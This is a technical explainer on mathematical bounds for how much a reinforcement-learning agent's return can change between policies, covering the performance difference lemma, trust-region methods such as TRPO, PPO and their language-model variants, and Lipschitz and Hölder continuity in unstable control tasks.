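# Bounds on how much an agent's value estimates can change from one policy to another

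## Policies, value functions and what a bound across policies can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take in an environment. The agent's way of choosing actions is called its policy. A bound across policies is a mathematical limit on how much a policy's value, or an estimate of that value, can change when the policy changes. Agents often have to compare untried policies by their estimated rewards. If two nearly identical policies can lead to very different rewards, an accurate estimate for one may be a poor guide to the other, and a bound gives the most that their values can differ.

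### Policies and returns

At each step the agent observes a state, meaning everything about the current situation that affects what happens next, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, perhaps partly at random, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. Researchers usually assume that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and they call such a model a Markov decision process.

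A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. With two actions and twenty states, there are 2 to the power 20 deterministic policies alone, more than a million, so an agent cannot simply try them all and keep the best.

A policy's return is the total reward it is expected to earn. Most work discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by gamma to the power t, where gamma is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. First, if gamma is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the total stays finite even when the task never ends. Second, it favours reaching a goal sooner. With gamma at 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

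Murphy also interprets the discount as a chance of 1 - gamma that the interaction stops at each step. If gamma is 0.99, the interaction lasts about 100 steps on average. This number, 1/(1 - gamma), is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It also limits the return, so if the reward at each step is at most 1, no policy can have a value above 100.

### Value functions, critics and old data

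The value function of a policy, written V, gives the expected return from each state if the agent follows that policy. The Q-function, written Q, gives the expected return if the agent takes a given action in a state and then follows the policy. Both depend on the policy. If the policy changes in one state, V and Q can also change in distant states from which the agent may later reach it.

We can compute these functions using the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus gamma times the expected value of the next state. For a known environment with finitely many states, this gives one linear equation per state, and a computer can solve these equations exactly.

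In most problems of interest, the environment is unknown or has too many states for the agent to compute values exactly, so it has to estimate them. It can run the policy many times and average the total rewards, but each total sums many random rewards, so the averages converge slowly. Temporal difference learning is usually more efficient. After every step, it moves the estimate for the old state a little towards the reward just received plus gamma times the current estimate for the new state.

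A neural network that estimates value is called a critic, and the policy trained against it is called the actor. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the critic learns to predict value and training adjusts the actor to maximise that prediction. The actor therefore drifts towards actions with high predicted value, including some whose value the critic overestimates.

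Mistakes of this kind matter most when the agent cannot check them. In health care, finance or robotics, it is often not feasible to try out a new policy, but there may be a large record of what an earlier policy did. Off-policy evaluation uses such a record to estimate the return of a different policy. For example, a hospital might use its records of current practice to estimate how patients would have fared under another treatment rule. Offline reinforcement learning searches for a good policy using only the fixed dataset.

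The new policy may take an action that the old one never took in a given state. The data then contain no outcome for that action, but a critic still outputs a value for it. Murphy warns that querying a Q-function on actions too unlike the data can produce "artefacts similar to an adversarial attack", in which someone makes small changes to a network's input to cause a badly wrong output.

Jeen shows how large the errors can get, using a simulated maze where no policy can earn more than 1,000. One learning method predicted higher values as the dataset became smaller and worse, although every resulting policy earned little. One remedy is pessimism, which lowers a value estimate in proportion to its uncertainty before the agent chooses.

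### Lipschitz constants, total variation distance and uniform bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. The function 3x has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so changing x by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3. The function x squared has no Lipschitz constant over all numbers, because it gets steeper without limit, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) distinguishes uniform Lipschitz continuity, where one constant applies to the whole space, from local Lipschitz continuity, where each neighbourhood may need its own.

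A Lipschitz constant requires a way to measure distance between inputs. For policies, a common choice is total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV ranges from 0 to 1, and for a finite set of actions it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. If, in some state, one policy turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and another gives each action probability 0.5, the TV between them in that state is (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.2.

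A uniform bound is a single limit that holds for every policy in a stated class. If the estimates for three policies are off by 2, 5 and 9, then 9 is a uniform bound on the error. An infinite class of policies may have no uniform bound. For example, if the estimate for policy number n is off by n, then every error is finite, but there is no number that all the errors stay below.

The difference between a bound for each policy and a bound for all of them at once matters in practice. If a method's estimate for any one policy, fixed in advance, has a 1 per cent chance of being off by more than 5, then across 1,000 policies about ten estimates will be off by more than 5. An agent that picks the policy with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement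 Learning*, make this objection to most earlier work on off-policy evaluation, which gave guarantees for a fixed policy, but the policy a learner ends up with depends on the data.

### The ledge

A slight change in behaviour can greatly change an agent's expected reward. For example, an agent walks along a narrow path and earns a reward of 1 for each step it starts on the path. At each step it can stay on the path or step off, which permanently ends all reward. The discount factor gamma is 0.99.

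If the agent always stays on the path, the value V of being there satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × V, so V = 1/(1 - 0.99) = 100. If it instead steps off with probability 0.01 at each step, it still collects 1 at that step but continues along the path only with probability 0.99. Then V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V = 1/(1 - 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3. The TV between the two policies is only 0.01, but the value falls by about half.

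Most of the loss in value comes from repeating the risk. An agent that runs the 1 per cent risk once and is careful afterwards loses almost nothing, since its value is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1, or 99.01. An agent that runs the same risk at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of still being on the path after 100 steps. On Murphy's reading of the discount, a gamma of 0.99 amounts to a 1 per cent chance per step that everything stops. Taking the risk at every step adds a second 1 per cent, which cuts the expected number of rewarded steps from 100 to about 50.

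The same carelessness lowers the value more when the agent looks further ahead. With gamma at 0.9, the value falls only from 10 to about 9.2, but with gamma at 0.999 it falls from 1,000 to about 91.

At gamma = 0.99, the return changed by 49.7 when the policy changed by 0.01 in TV, a ratio of nearly 5,000. Any Lipschitz constant that covers this task must be at least that large. A finite constant still exists, and a general formula in TV and the effective horizon gives an upper bound on such losses in advance.

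Old data can also be misleading in the ledge example. If the data come from an agent that never stepped off, they fit equally well whether stepping off is harmless or fatal. Assuming it is harmless gives the careless policy a value of 100, which is wrong by about 50, and more data from the same agent would not reveal the error.

### Four things a bound may limit

A bound may limit how much the true value changes when the policy changes. That change depends on the environment and the discount, not on any data or network used to estimate value. The drop from 100 to 50.3 is an example of such a change.

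A bound can also limit the error of the value estimates across all policies in a class. Yin and colleagues require that, with high probability, the largest gap between estimated and true value in the class be at most a small number epsilon. Similar policies can still have very different values under this guarantee. Estimates of 99 for the careful walker and 51 for the careless one differ by 48, even though each is within 1 of the true value.

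Engineers can also limit how strongly a trained network responds to changes in its input by bounding its Lipschitz constant. This constant doesn't measure how accurate a critic's outputs are. A critic that outputs 75 for every input has a constant of zero, the lowest possible, but it rates both walkers the same.

Smoothness can even force the critic into error. Suppose the critic's input is the agent's distance from the edge of the path, and the agent always stays when it can. The true value is 100 right up to the edge and 0 just beyond it. The output of a network with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot jump, so very close to the edge it must be off by about 50 or more on at least one side.

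The last kind of bound limits how much a fixed policy's value can change when the rewards change, with one constant for every policy. If the reward on the ledge rises from 1 to 1.1 per step, the careful policy's value rises from 100 to 110, and the careless policy's from 50.3 to about 55.3. More generally, if no reward changes by more than 0.1, no policy in any environment with this discount can gain or lose more than 0.1 × 100 = 10. The constant is therefore 100, the effective horizon. Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of agents whose beliefs are less definite than a single probability distribution, takes a uniform constant of this kind as an axiom.

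In the same tiny environment, the constant for changes in reward is 100, while the ratio for changes in policy is nearly 5,000. Results about one of these four quantities do not apply to another without further argument, though sometimes the argument is short. For example, if every estimate is within 1 of the true value, and two true values differ by at most 49.7, then the two estimates differ by at most 51.7.

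Even in a smooth environment, where similar states give similar rewards and lead to similar states, extra assumptions are often needed to make the value functions smooth. Le Lan and colleagues worked out when smoothness in the environment makes values smooth from state to state under a given policy, and gave counterexamples for the implications that fail. Their theorem shows that Q is uniformly Lipschitz if the rewards, transitions and policy are all Lipschitz and gamma × L × (1 + M) is less than 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions and M is that of the policy.

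This condition is strict when gamma is 0.99. Even if L is exactly 1, M has to stay below about 0.01, so the action probabilities can hardly vary from one state to the next. Deterministic policies are even more restricted. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if the states form a connected continuum and the actions are a discrete set, a continuous deterministic policy must take the same action in every state. This part of the theorem therefore doesn't cover a policy that brakes in some states and accelerates in others.

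## How far a small change of policy can move the return

The effect of a policy change on the return depends on how often the new policy acts differently and how much each different action raises or lowers the return. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford published the performance difference lemma, an identity that combines the two exactly. The lemma gives a bound on the difference in return between any two policies, and the standard algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning developed from attempts to use it.

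### The performance difference lemma

Take an old policy and a new one, and write J for a policy's return. The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s), where Q and V are the old policy's value functions. It measures how much the agent gains by taking action a once in state s and then going back to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The lemma is

J(new) - J(old) = E[A(s₀, a₀) + gamma × A(s₁, a₁) + gamma² × A(s₂, a₂) + ...],

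where s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on are the states and actions in a run of the new policy, and E is the average over such runs.

The proof uses the Bellman equation, by which each advantage equals, on average, the reward plus gamma × V(next state) - V(current state). When this is substituted into the sum, each step adds a discounted V for the state the agent reaches, and the following step subtracts the same quantity. These terms cancel, leaving only the discounted rewards and -V(s₀). The discounted rewards sum to J(new) on average, and V(s₀) averages to J(old) because both policies start from the same states.

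We can check the lemma on the ledge example, with the careful policy as the old one. Staying on the path has an advantage of 0, and stepping off has an advantage of 1 - 100 = -99. The careless walker steps off with probability 0.01, so it loses 0.99 on average at each step on the path. Its discounted number of steps there is 50.25, and 0.99 × 50.25 = 49.7, which is the true difference in return.

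### A limit for every pair of policies

In every state, the old policy's own average advantage is zero. The new policy's average advantage there comes only from the probability it moves from some actions to others. TV is the amount of probability it moves, and each unit can gain or lose at most the spread of Q, meaning the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in that state. The discounts 1, gamma, gamma² and so on sum to 1/(1 - gamma), so

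|J(new) - J(old)| ≤ 1/(1 - gamma) × TV × spread of Q,

with TV and the spread each at their largest over all states.

For the ledge this gives 100 × 0.01 × 99 = 99, about twice the true change of 49.7. The limit is too high because it counts 100 discounted steps on the path, while the careless walker spends only about 50 there. The lemma also holds if we swap the policies and treat the careless one as the old one. Staying is then worth 50.7 and stepping off is worth 1, so the spread is 49.7, and the careful walker does spend 100 discounted steps on the path. The limit is now 100 × 0.01 × 49.7 = 49.7, exactly the true change. So we can't shrink the formula by a constant factor and still have it hold for every pair of policies.

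If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the spread of Q cannot exceed the effective horizon. The return then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 - gamma)² with respect to TV. When gamma is 0.99 this is 10,000, for all policies in all environments with such rewards. The ledge comes close to it: a walker that steps off with probability 0.0001 loses 0.98, a ratio of about 9,800. (For deterministic policies the limit is useless, since any two that differ in a state have a TV of 1 there.)

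### TRPO and CPO

An agent cannot use the lemma directly to improve its policy, because the lemma averages over the states that the new policy visits, and the agent would have to run that policy to find them. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, used the states that the old policy visits instead. This gives the surrogate L, an estimate of the new return that the agent can compute from data it already has. The surrogate is accurate for very small changes of policy, because its value and gradient match those of the true return at the old policy.

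To limit the error for larger changes, suppose that TV is at most α in every state. We can then imagine running the two policies side by side in such a way that they choose the same action with probability at least 1 - α at each step. After t steps, the chance that they have ever differed is at most tα. As long as they have not differed they are in the same state, and the surrogate makes no error. Once they have differed, the error at each step depends on the new policy's average advantage, which is itself at most 2α times the largest advantage, A_max. The error is therefore a product of two factors that both shrink with α, and adding it up over all steps gives

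J(new) ≥ L(new) - 4 × gamma × A_max × α² / (1 - gamma)².

Kakade and Langford proved a similar bound, but only for new policies that mix the old policy with another in fixed proportions. Schulman and colleagues extended it to any pair of policies that choose actions at random.

In the ledge example, changing from the careful policy to the careless one gives a surrogate of 100 - 99 = 1 and a penalty of 392. The bound therefore guarantees a return of at least -391, which is uninformative because returns in this task cannot be negative. If the careless policy's risk is a tenth as large, 0.001 per step, the surrogate is 90.1 and the true return is 91.0. The penalty falls by a factor of 100 to 3.9, so the bound guarantees a return of at least 86.2.

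A penalty that is quadratic in TV makes steady improvement possible. If the surrogate rises in some direction, the rise is roughly proportional to the size of the step and the penalty to its square, so the rise exceeds the penalty when the step is small enough. An agent that always moves to the policy with the highest surrogate minus penalty can never lower its return, because keeping the old policy has zero penalty.

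With gamma near 1 the penalty is huge, and Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that it would make the steps very small in practice. Their algorithm, TRPO, drops the penalty and instead maximises the surrogate within a trust region, a set of policies close to the old one. It measures closeness by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. A small KL divergence implies a small TV, since TV² is at most half of it. TRPO limits the average KL divergence over visited states, because a limit at every state would mean far too many constraints. These changes give up the guarantee, but TRPO still tended to improve steadily on simulated walking robots and Atari games.

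*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) brought the theory closer to this practice. Its bound replaces one of the two factors of maximum TV with the average TV over the states the old policy visits. The paper also bounds how much return one trust-region update can lose. With gamma at 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, this bound is about 1,400 times the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. If returns cannot exceed 100, the bound is uninformative unless that advantage is below about 0.07.

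Their algorithm, CPO, is for agents that must also keep some quantity, such as damage to a robot, below a limit. The same theorem bounds how far an update can overshoot the limit. According to Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, CPO in practice tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it badly, partly because it relies on noisy estimates of that quantity. They change the measure of distance between policies so that it becomes infinite at the edge of the safe set, which keeps every trust region inside that set. Their practical algorithm has to estimate this distance too, and in their experiments it reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

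### PPO's clipping

TRPO's constrained optimisation is hard to scale to large networks. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), published in 2017, uses a rule that needs less computation. For each action in the data, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Training raises this ratio for actions that turned out better than expected, typically up to 1.2, and lowers it for actions that turned out worse, to no less than about 0.8. Outside this range, PPO ignores updates that would move the ratio further from 1 but allows those that would move it back.

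Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain how PPO's limit on the probability ratio approximates a trust region. The total variation (TV) between the old and new policies in a state equals half the average of |ratio - 1| over actions drawn from the old policy. PPO limits |ratio - 1| for the one action in the data, which amounts to estimating that average from a single sample.

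That estimate can be very poor. Suppose a walker on the ledge raises its risk of stepping off from 0.01 to 0.02, a TV of 0.01. If the sampled action is staying, the ratio is 0.98/0.99 and the estimate is about 0.005. If it is stepping off, the ratio is 2 and the estimate is 0.5. The estimate is right on average, but 99 times in 100 it is about half the true value, and once in 100 it is fifty times the true value.

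### Language models and the number of tokens

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Usually, the model receives a single reward at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no discount. Gamma is then 1, which makes both the effective horizon and TRPO's penalty infinite.

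Qi and colleagues derive replacements for responses of at most T tokens. Let L' be the gain that the surrogate predicts, R_max the largest possible reward, and S the sum of the TVs at all the tokens of a response, averaged over responses from the old policy. Then both of these hold:

J(new) - J(old) ≥ L' - 2 × R_max × T(T - 1) × TV²

J(new) - J(old) ≥ L' - 4 × R_max × S

In the quadratic bound, TV is the largest total variation distance between the two policies at any state. Both bounds start from an exact formula in which the error at each token is the change in that token's probability multiplied by the change in the distribution of everything after it. With T - t tokens left, the total variation distance between the two policies' continuations is at most (T - t) × TV, and summing this over all tokens gives the factor T(T - 1). A total variation distance is also never more than 1, and using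 1 in place of (T - t) × TV gives the bound with S.

With T = 4,000, rewards up to 1 and a TV of 0.01 at every token, the quadratic penalty is 2 × 4,000 × 3,999 × 0.0001, or about 3,200. The return can't fall by more than 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. The sum S is 40, which gives a penalty of 160, and that is also too large.

The quadratic penalty is below 1 only when TV is below about 0.00018. Certifying an improvement requires an even smaller TV, because the predicted gain L' must exceed the penalty. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, L' is at most T × TV, so it can exceed the penalty only if TV is below 1/(2(T - 1)), or about 0.000125.

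The bound with S can be tighter than the quadratic bound when few tokens change. Suppose the new policy differs from the old one at only ten tokens of each response, with a TV of 0.02 at each. Then S is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.8, while the quadratic penalty is about 12,800.

### Tighter bounds and Trust Region Masking

A model's probabilities can change even without training. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute updates with another, and small numerical differences between the programs alter the probabilities. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, a tiny difference can change which subnetworks are used. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a token can then have a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other.

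For a response of T tokens, some bounds have penalties that grow more slowly than T². One uses the fact that KL divergences add up along a response. If the KL divergence is at most δ at each token, then after t tokens it is at most tδ, so the total variation distance (TV) is at most √(tδ/2) and the total penalty grows as T^1.5. Another bound multiplies the largest token-level TV by the TV between whole responses, and its penalty grows in proportion to T if the whole-response TV stays fixed.

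Li and colleagues compare the bounds for a response of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token and rewards between 0 and 1. The classical penalty is 1,677, or 839 if the largest token-level total variation (TV) distance is known to be 0.005. With the same token-level TV, the bound that grows as T to the power 1.5, where T is the number of tokens, gives 24.7. If the TV between whole responses is also known to be 0.05, the best bound gives 4.1.

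The bound of 4.1 is about 400 times smaller than 1,677, but it is still above the maximum reward of 1. These figures also give a much simpler guarantee, since the return can change by at most 0.05 if the distributions over whole responses have a TV of 0.05 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound of 4.1 can certify an improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1, even though the true gain cannot exceed 0.05.

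All of these surrogate-error bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token. Limiting the average divergence isn't enough. Li and colleagues show this with two policies that agree everywhere except in one context, which arises with probability p and where the KL divergence is 1. As p shrinks, the average goes to zero but the maximum stays at 1.

Li and colleagues' method, Trust Region Masking, computes the KL divergence at every token and discards the whole response if any token exceeds a threshold. Skipping only the tokens above the threshold would remove some terms from the update but leave the two policies just as far apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that discarding whole responses partly shares this problem. The bound requires the limit to hold in every context the model can reach, in which case there is nothing to discard. If the limit fails in any context, the bound does not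 apply, even when nearly all responses pass. Masking still provides a check on whether the limit holds and protects against the most destructive updates. They advise developers to monitor whether more than 70 per cent of responses pass.

In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model, PPO's clipping made training less stable, while masking kept it stable. The KL threshold for single tokens was 0.05, 500 times the value in the paper's numerical example. A threshold of 0.1 failed on its own, as did a loose limit on the average KL, but combining them worked.

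Masking also penalises long responses. If each token independently has a 1 in 4,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a response of 400 tokens passes 90 per cent of the time, and one of 4,000 tokens only 37 per cent. Li and colleagues propose variants that avoid this by averaging over the response, though most of these have weaker guarantees.

### Replacing the ratio with a divergence

PPO's one-sample estimate is especially misleading for language models, because they have vocabularies of many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point. Qi and colleagues give an example with two tokens. One rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, so its ratio is 100 and clipping blocks the update, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a change about 19 times as large, but clipping allows it because its ratio, 0.81, is inside the permitted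 range. On the ledge, lowering the probability of staying from 0.99 to 0.80 would cut the return from 50.3 to 4.8.

DPPO keeps PPO's one-sided rule but applies it to an estimate of TV. In its simplest form, the estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. This estimate never exceeds the true TV, so the rule can miss a large shift among the other tokens. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

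To test stability, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should reach 100 per cent accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. Training also collapsed when the trust region was centred on probabilities recomputed by the training program. The region had to be centred on the policy that generated the data, which is the policy used in the bound.

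They then looked for the updates that caused the instability. Starting from an unstable method, they blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 after a bad response. This stabilised training, even though such updates never made up more than 0.5 per cent of the total. Blocking only the updates that lowered the probability by more than 0.8 was not enough to stabilise it.

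Clipping also slowed learning. When Qi and colleagues removed the limit for tokens with probability below 0.1, training sped up considerably. The tokens that clipping blocked most often included numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which matter in working through a problem.

In larger experiments, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO, a widely used variant of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. On one conversational task with a learned reward, DPPO reached a reward of 51.3 after 150 steps, against 36.7 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark of open-ended instructions, its length-adjusted win rate was 80.9 per cent, against 77.1 for GRPO. Later versions of the model earned still more reward but did worse on AlpacaEval. These bounds concern only the reward used in training, so they don't protect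 against flaws in that reward.

Another group, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), got more mixed results in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with many variants of the trust region. DPPO averaged 39.0 on four mathematics benchmarks, against 27.7 for GRPO, but its lead on programming was only 53.8 to 52.4. DAPO, which keeps PPO's ratio and slightly raises the upper clipping limit, scored 34.6 on mathematics, more than half of DPPO's gain over GRPO, and beat DPPO on programming with 54.3.

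### Stricter limits for early tokens

DPPO applies the same threshold to every token, but the error formula implies that early tokens matter more. A change at token t can affect the T - t tokens after it, so a change at the first token can do far more damage than one near the end.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, build this into an algorithm called CPPO. Its TV threshold rises gradually along the response, ending 25 per cent higher than it began. CPPO also keeps a running total of the divergence and tightens the threshold for the next tokens if the early ones have used up their allowance. With the settings for one of their models, this cuts the worst-case penalty to an eighth of its value under a uniform threshold, but for 8,000 tokens the penalty is still about 360,000, down from about 2.9 million.

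The table gives the average scores that Mao and colleagues report on three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each score is the method's best during training. TRM-Max is Trust Region Masking with a limit on the largest divergence, and TRM-Avg limits the average divergence. CISPO has no trust region and only caps the weight of each token in the update.

| Method | 1.7B | 1.7B-Base | 8B-Base | 30B-A3B-Base |
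|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| TRM-Max | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| TRM-Avg | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

CPPO did best on all four models, and the comparison with DPPO is fairly well controlled because both used the same estimate of TV and the same basic threshold. Performance fell when Mao and colleagues shuffled CPPO's thresholds among positions, which suggests that the order of the thresholds matters, not just their variety. TRM-Max, which limits the quantity used in the theorems, scored below ordinary clipping on two of the four models.

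### Why training works when the guarantee is empty

Qi and colleagues set the TV threshold at 0.15 or 0.2 in their experiments. For a response of 4,000 tokens, that is roughly a thousand times the level at which the quadratic penalty falls below 1. Training still usually works, so the worst-case calculation must leave out whatever explains its success.

The spread of Q is the most likely reason the bounds are loose. The bounds for language models allow for every token deciding between full reward and none, but in most text a different word often leads to the same answer. Suppose the choice matters at only 20 tokens out of 4,000. Then a TV of 0.01 at every token can change the return by at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, whereas the same calculation would give 40 if every token mattered. This explanation fits the finding that a tiny share of updates caused the collapses, but confirming it would require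 measuring Q at individual tokens.

Fresh data also help. In the stability test, the model wrote a new batch of responses after every four updates. If an update made the policy worse, the next batch would contain the worse responses and their lower rewards, and training could correct the policy. The worst-case bound covers a single update, so it does not account for later corrections. An offline learner cannot rely on them because it collects no new data.

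The trust region may also matter less than its theory implies. CISPO, which has no trust region, came second on both of the smallest models. But it collapsed on the largest, and methods without a trust region also collapsed in Qi and colleagues' stability test, so some limit seems necessary at least some of the time. I wouldn't credit the theorems with the size of that limit, which came from tuning. They were a better guide to which policy to measure from and which tokens to restrict most.

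Tuned thresholds may not carry over to other tasks. On the ledge, a TV of 0.15 would let the return fall from 100 to 6.3. A threshold that works for mathematics problems would need retesting on any task where a single wrong action can end all reward.

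## Chaotic control tasks, where returns are not Lipschitz in the policy's parameters

The TV bound doesn't help with deterministic policies, since any two that choose different actions in a state have a TV distance of 1 there. This is a serious gap for controllers that can set a motor's torque to any number in a range, because torques of 0.500 and 0.501 are as far apart in TV as 0.500 and 5. When two such controllers differ slightly in every state, the bound allows the return to change by its whole range.

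Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, met this problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's behaviour. They replace TV with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic policies this is just the distance between their actions, here 0.001. The performance difference lemma then gives

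|J(new) - J(old)| ≤ 1/(1 - gamma) × average distance between actions × Lipschitz constant of Q.

This is the TV bound with the slope of Q in place of its spread. It helps only if Q has a Lipschitz constant.

### The condition for a Lipschitz value function

The standard condition, used by Le Lan and colleagues, is gamma × L × (1 + M) < 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the transitions and M that of the policy. It comes from comparing two runs of the same policy that start a distance d apart, where d combines the differences in state and first action. The next states are at most L × d apart, and the policy's actions there differ by at most M times the distance between those states. The combined distance is then at most K × d, with K = L × (1 + M), and after t steps it is at most K^t × d. If R is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, the discounted rewards at step t differ by at most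 R × d × (gamma × K)^t. These terms add up to R × d / (1 - gamma × K) if gamma × K is below 1. Otherwise the sum is infinite and gives no bound.

With gamma at 0.99 and R at 1, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of Q is 100 when K is 1, 198 when K is 1.005, and 10,000 when K is 1.01. Just above 1.01, the bound no longer applies. Maran and colleagues consider the condition for this bound unrealistic for most tasks. With gamma near 1, a policy whose actions change much with the state can meet the condition only if L is below 1, and then trajectories from all starting states would converge under any fixed sequence of actions.

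*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar et al., 2019) proves that the optimal policy's value function is Lipschitz in the state if gamma × L < 1, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the transition dynamics, even if the policy switches abruptly between actions. The paper too calls this a strong assumption, but notes that it is unnecessary when episodes end after a finite time.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because K is computed as if every reaction of the policy pushed states further apart. In one example, a ball sits near the crest of a ridge. Each step doubles its distance from the crest and adds the controller's push, and walls stop it at distance 1 on either side. A controller that pushes back by 1.5 times the current distance leaves the ball half as far away after each step. Here L is 2 and M is 1.5, so K is 5, even though distances halve. Gelada and colleagues also give a version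 that measures how much the environment and the policy together stretch distances, and it handles this case correctly.

### Smooth environments with unlimited slopes

Maran and colleagues show that a value function can fail to be Lipschitz even when the environment and the policy are both smooth. In their example, the state is a number between -1 and 1, there is only one action, and each step multiplies the state by 1.15 until it reaches either end. The reward equals the state. With gamma at 0.75, gamma × K is 0.86 and the value function has a slope of 7.27 at zero, which matches the formula. With gamma at 0.9, gamma × K is 1.035. The value is 0 at state 0 and about 0.18 at state 0.001, an average slope of 183. At state 0.000001 the value is about 0.0011, and the average slope from zero is 1,128. This slope keeps growing as the state approaches zero.

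They extend this to changes of policy. They prove that, for one smooth policy in one smooth environment, and for any constant, there is another equally smooth policy whose return differs from the first's by more than that constant times the average distance between their actions.

The ridge shows how this happens. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the distance from the crest, gamma is 0.99, and each controller applies a constant push. With no push, the ball stays on the crest and earns 100. A push of 1 sends it to the wall in one step, and it earns 1. With a push of one millionth, the ball's distance from the crest roughly doubles each step, so it reaches the wall after 20 steps and earns 17.3. Making the push a million times weaker therefore reduces the loss only from 99 to 82.7.

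The controller that pushes back is much less sensitive. If we add the same error of one millionth to all its pushes, the ball settles two millionths from the crest and the loss is about 0.0002.

### Lyapunov and Hölder exponents

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, describe this sensitivity with the maximal Lyapunov exponent from chaos theory, λ, which is the long-run rate at which nearby runs separate under a given policy. Two runs that start a small distance δ apart are about δ × e^(λt) apart after t steps. On the ridge with a constant push, distances double each step, so λ is log 2, or 0.69. Chaotic systems have a positive λ, but so do some systems that are unstable without being chaotic, like this one.

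If λ is below -log(gamma), the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state. For gamma = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01, which again means growth of about 1 per cent per step. But λ is a long-run average, whereas K is the worst stretch in any single step, so more policies pass this test. Above the threshold, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker property called Hölder continuity:

|J(θ') - J(θ)| ≤ C × |θ' - θ|^α, with α = -log(gamma)/λ.

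Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and C is a constant. The return is Lipschitz when the exponent α is 1. With a smaller exponent, the change in return still goes to zero as the parameter change does, but the ratio of the change in return to the parameter change can grow without limit.

The proof assumes that the distance between the runs after t steps is at most a constant multiple of δ × e^(λt). The runs then need about T = log(1/δ)/λ steps to separate fully. Rewards after step T add at most a constant multiple of gamma^T, which equals δ^α, to the difference in returns. Before step T, the separation grows faster than the discount shrinks it, so the largest terms come just before T and are also of order δ^α. This argument covers a change of starting state, and a form of the performance difference lemma extends it to a change of parameters.

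With gamma at 0.99 and λ at log 2, α is 0.0145, so making a parameter change a million times smaller reduces the bound only to 82 per cent of its former value. Each halving of the change delays the separation by one step, and one more step of discounting lowers the bound by 1 per cent. A millionth is about 20 halvings, and 0.99 to the power 20 is 0.82. On the ridge, the loss fell to 83.5 per cent, so the bound is close to the truth there.

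Maran and colleagues obtained a similar exponent, with log K in place of λ, and showed that no larger exponent is possible in general. Their bound covers every policy whose Lipschitz constant is at most M, whereas λ and C in Wang and colleagues' bound are specific to one policy. Their bound is no stronger in practice. If L and M are both 1, K is 2 and the exponent is again at most 0.0145.

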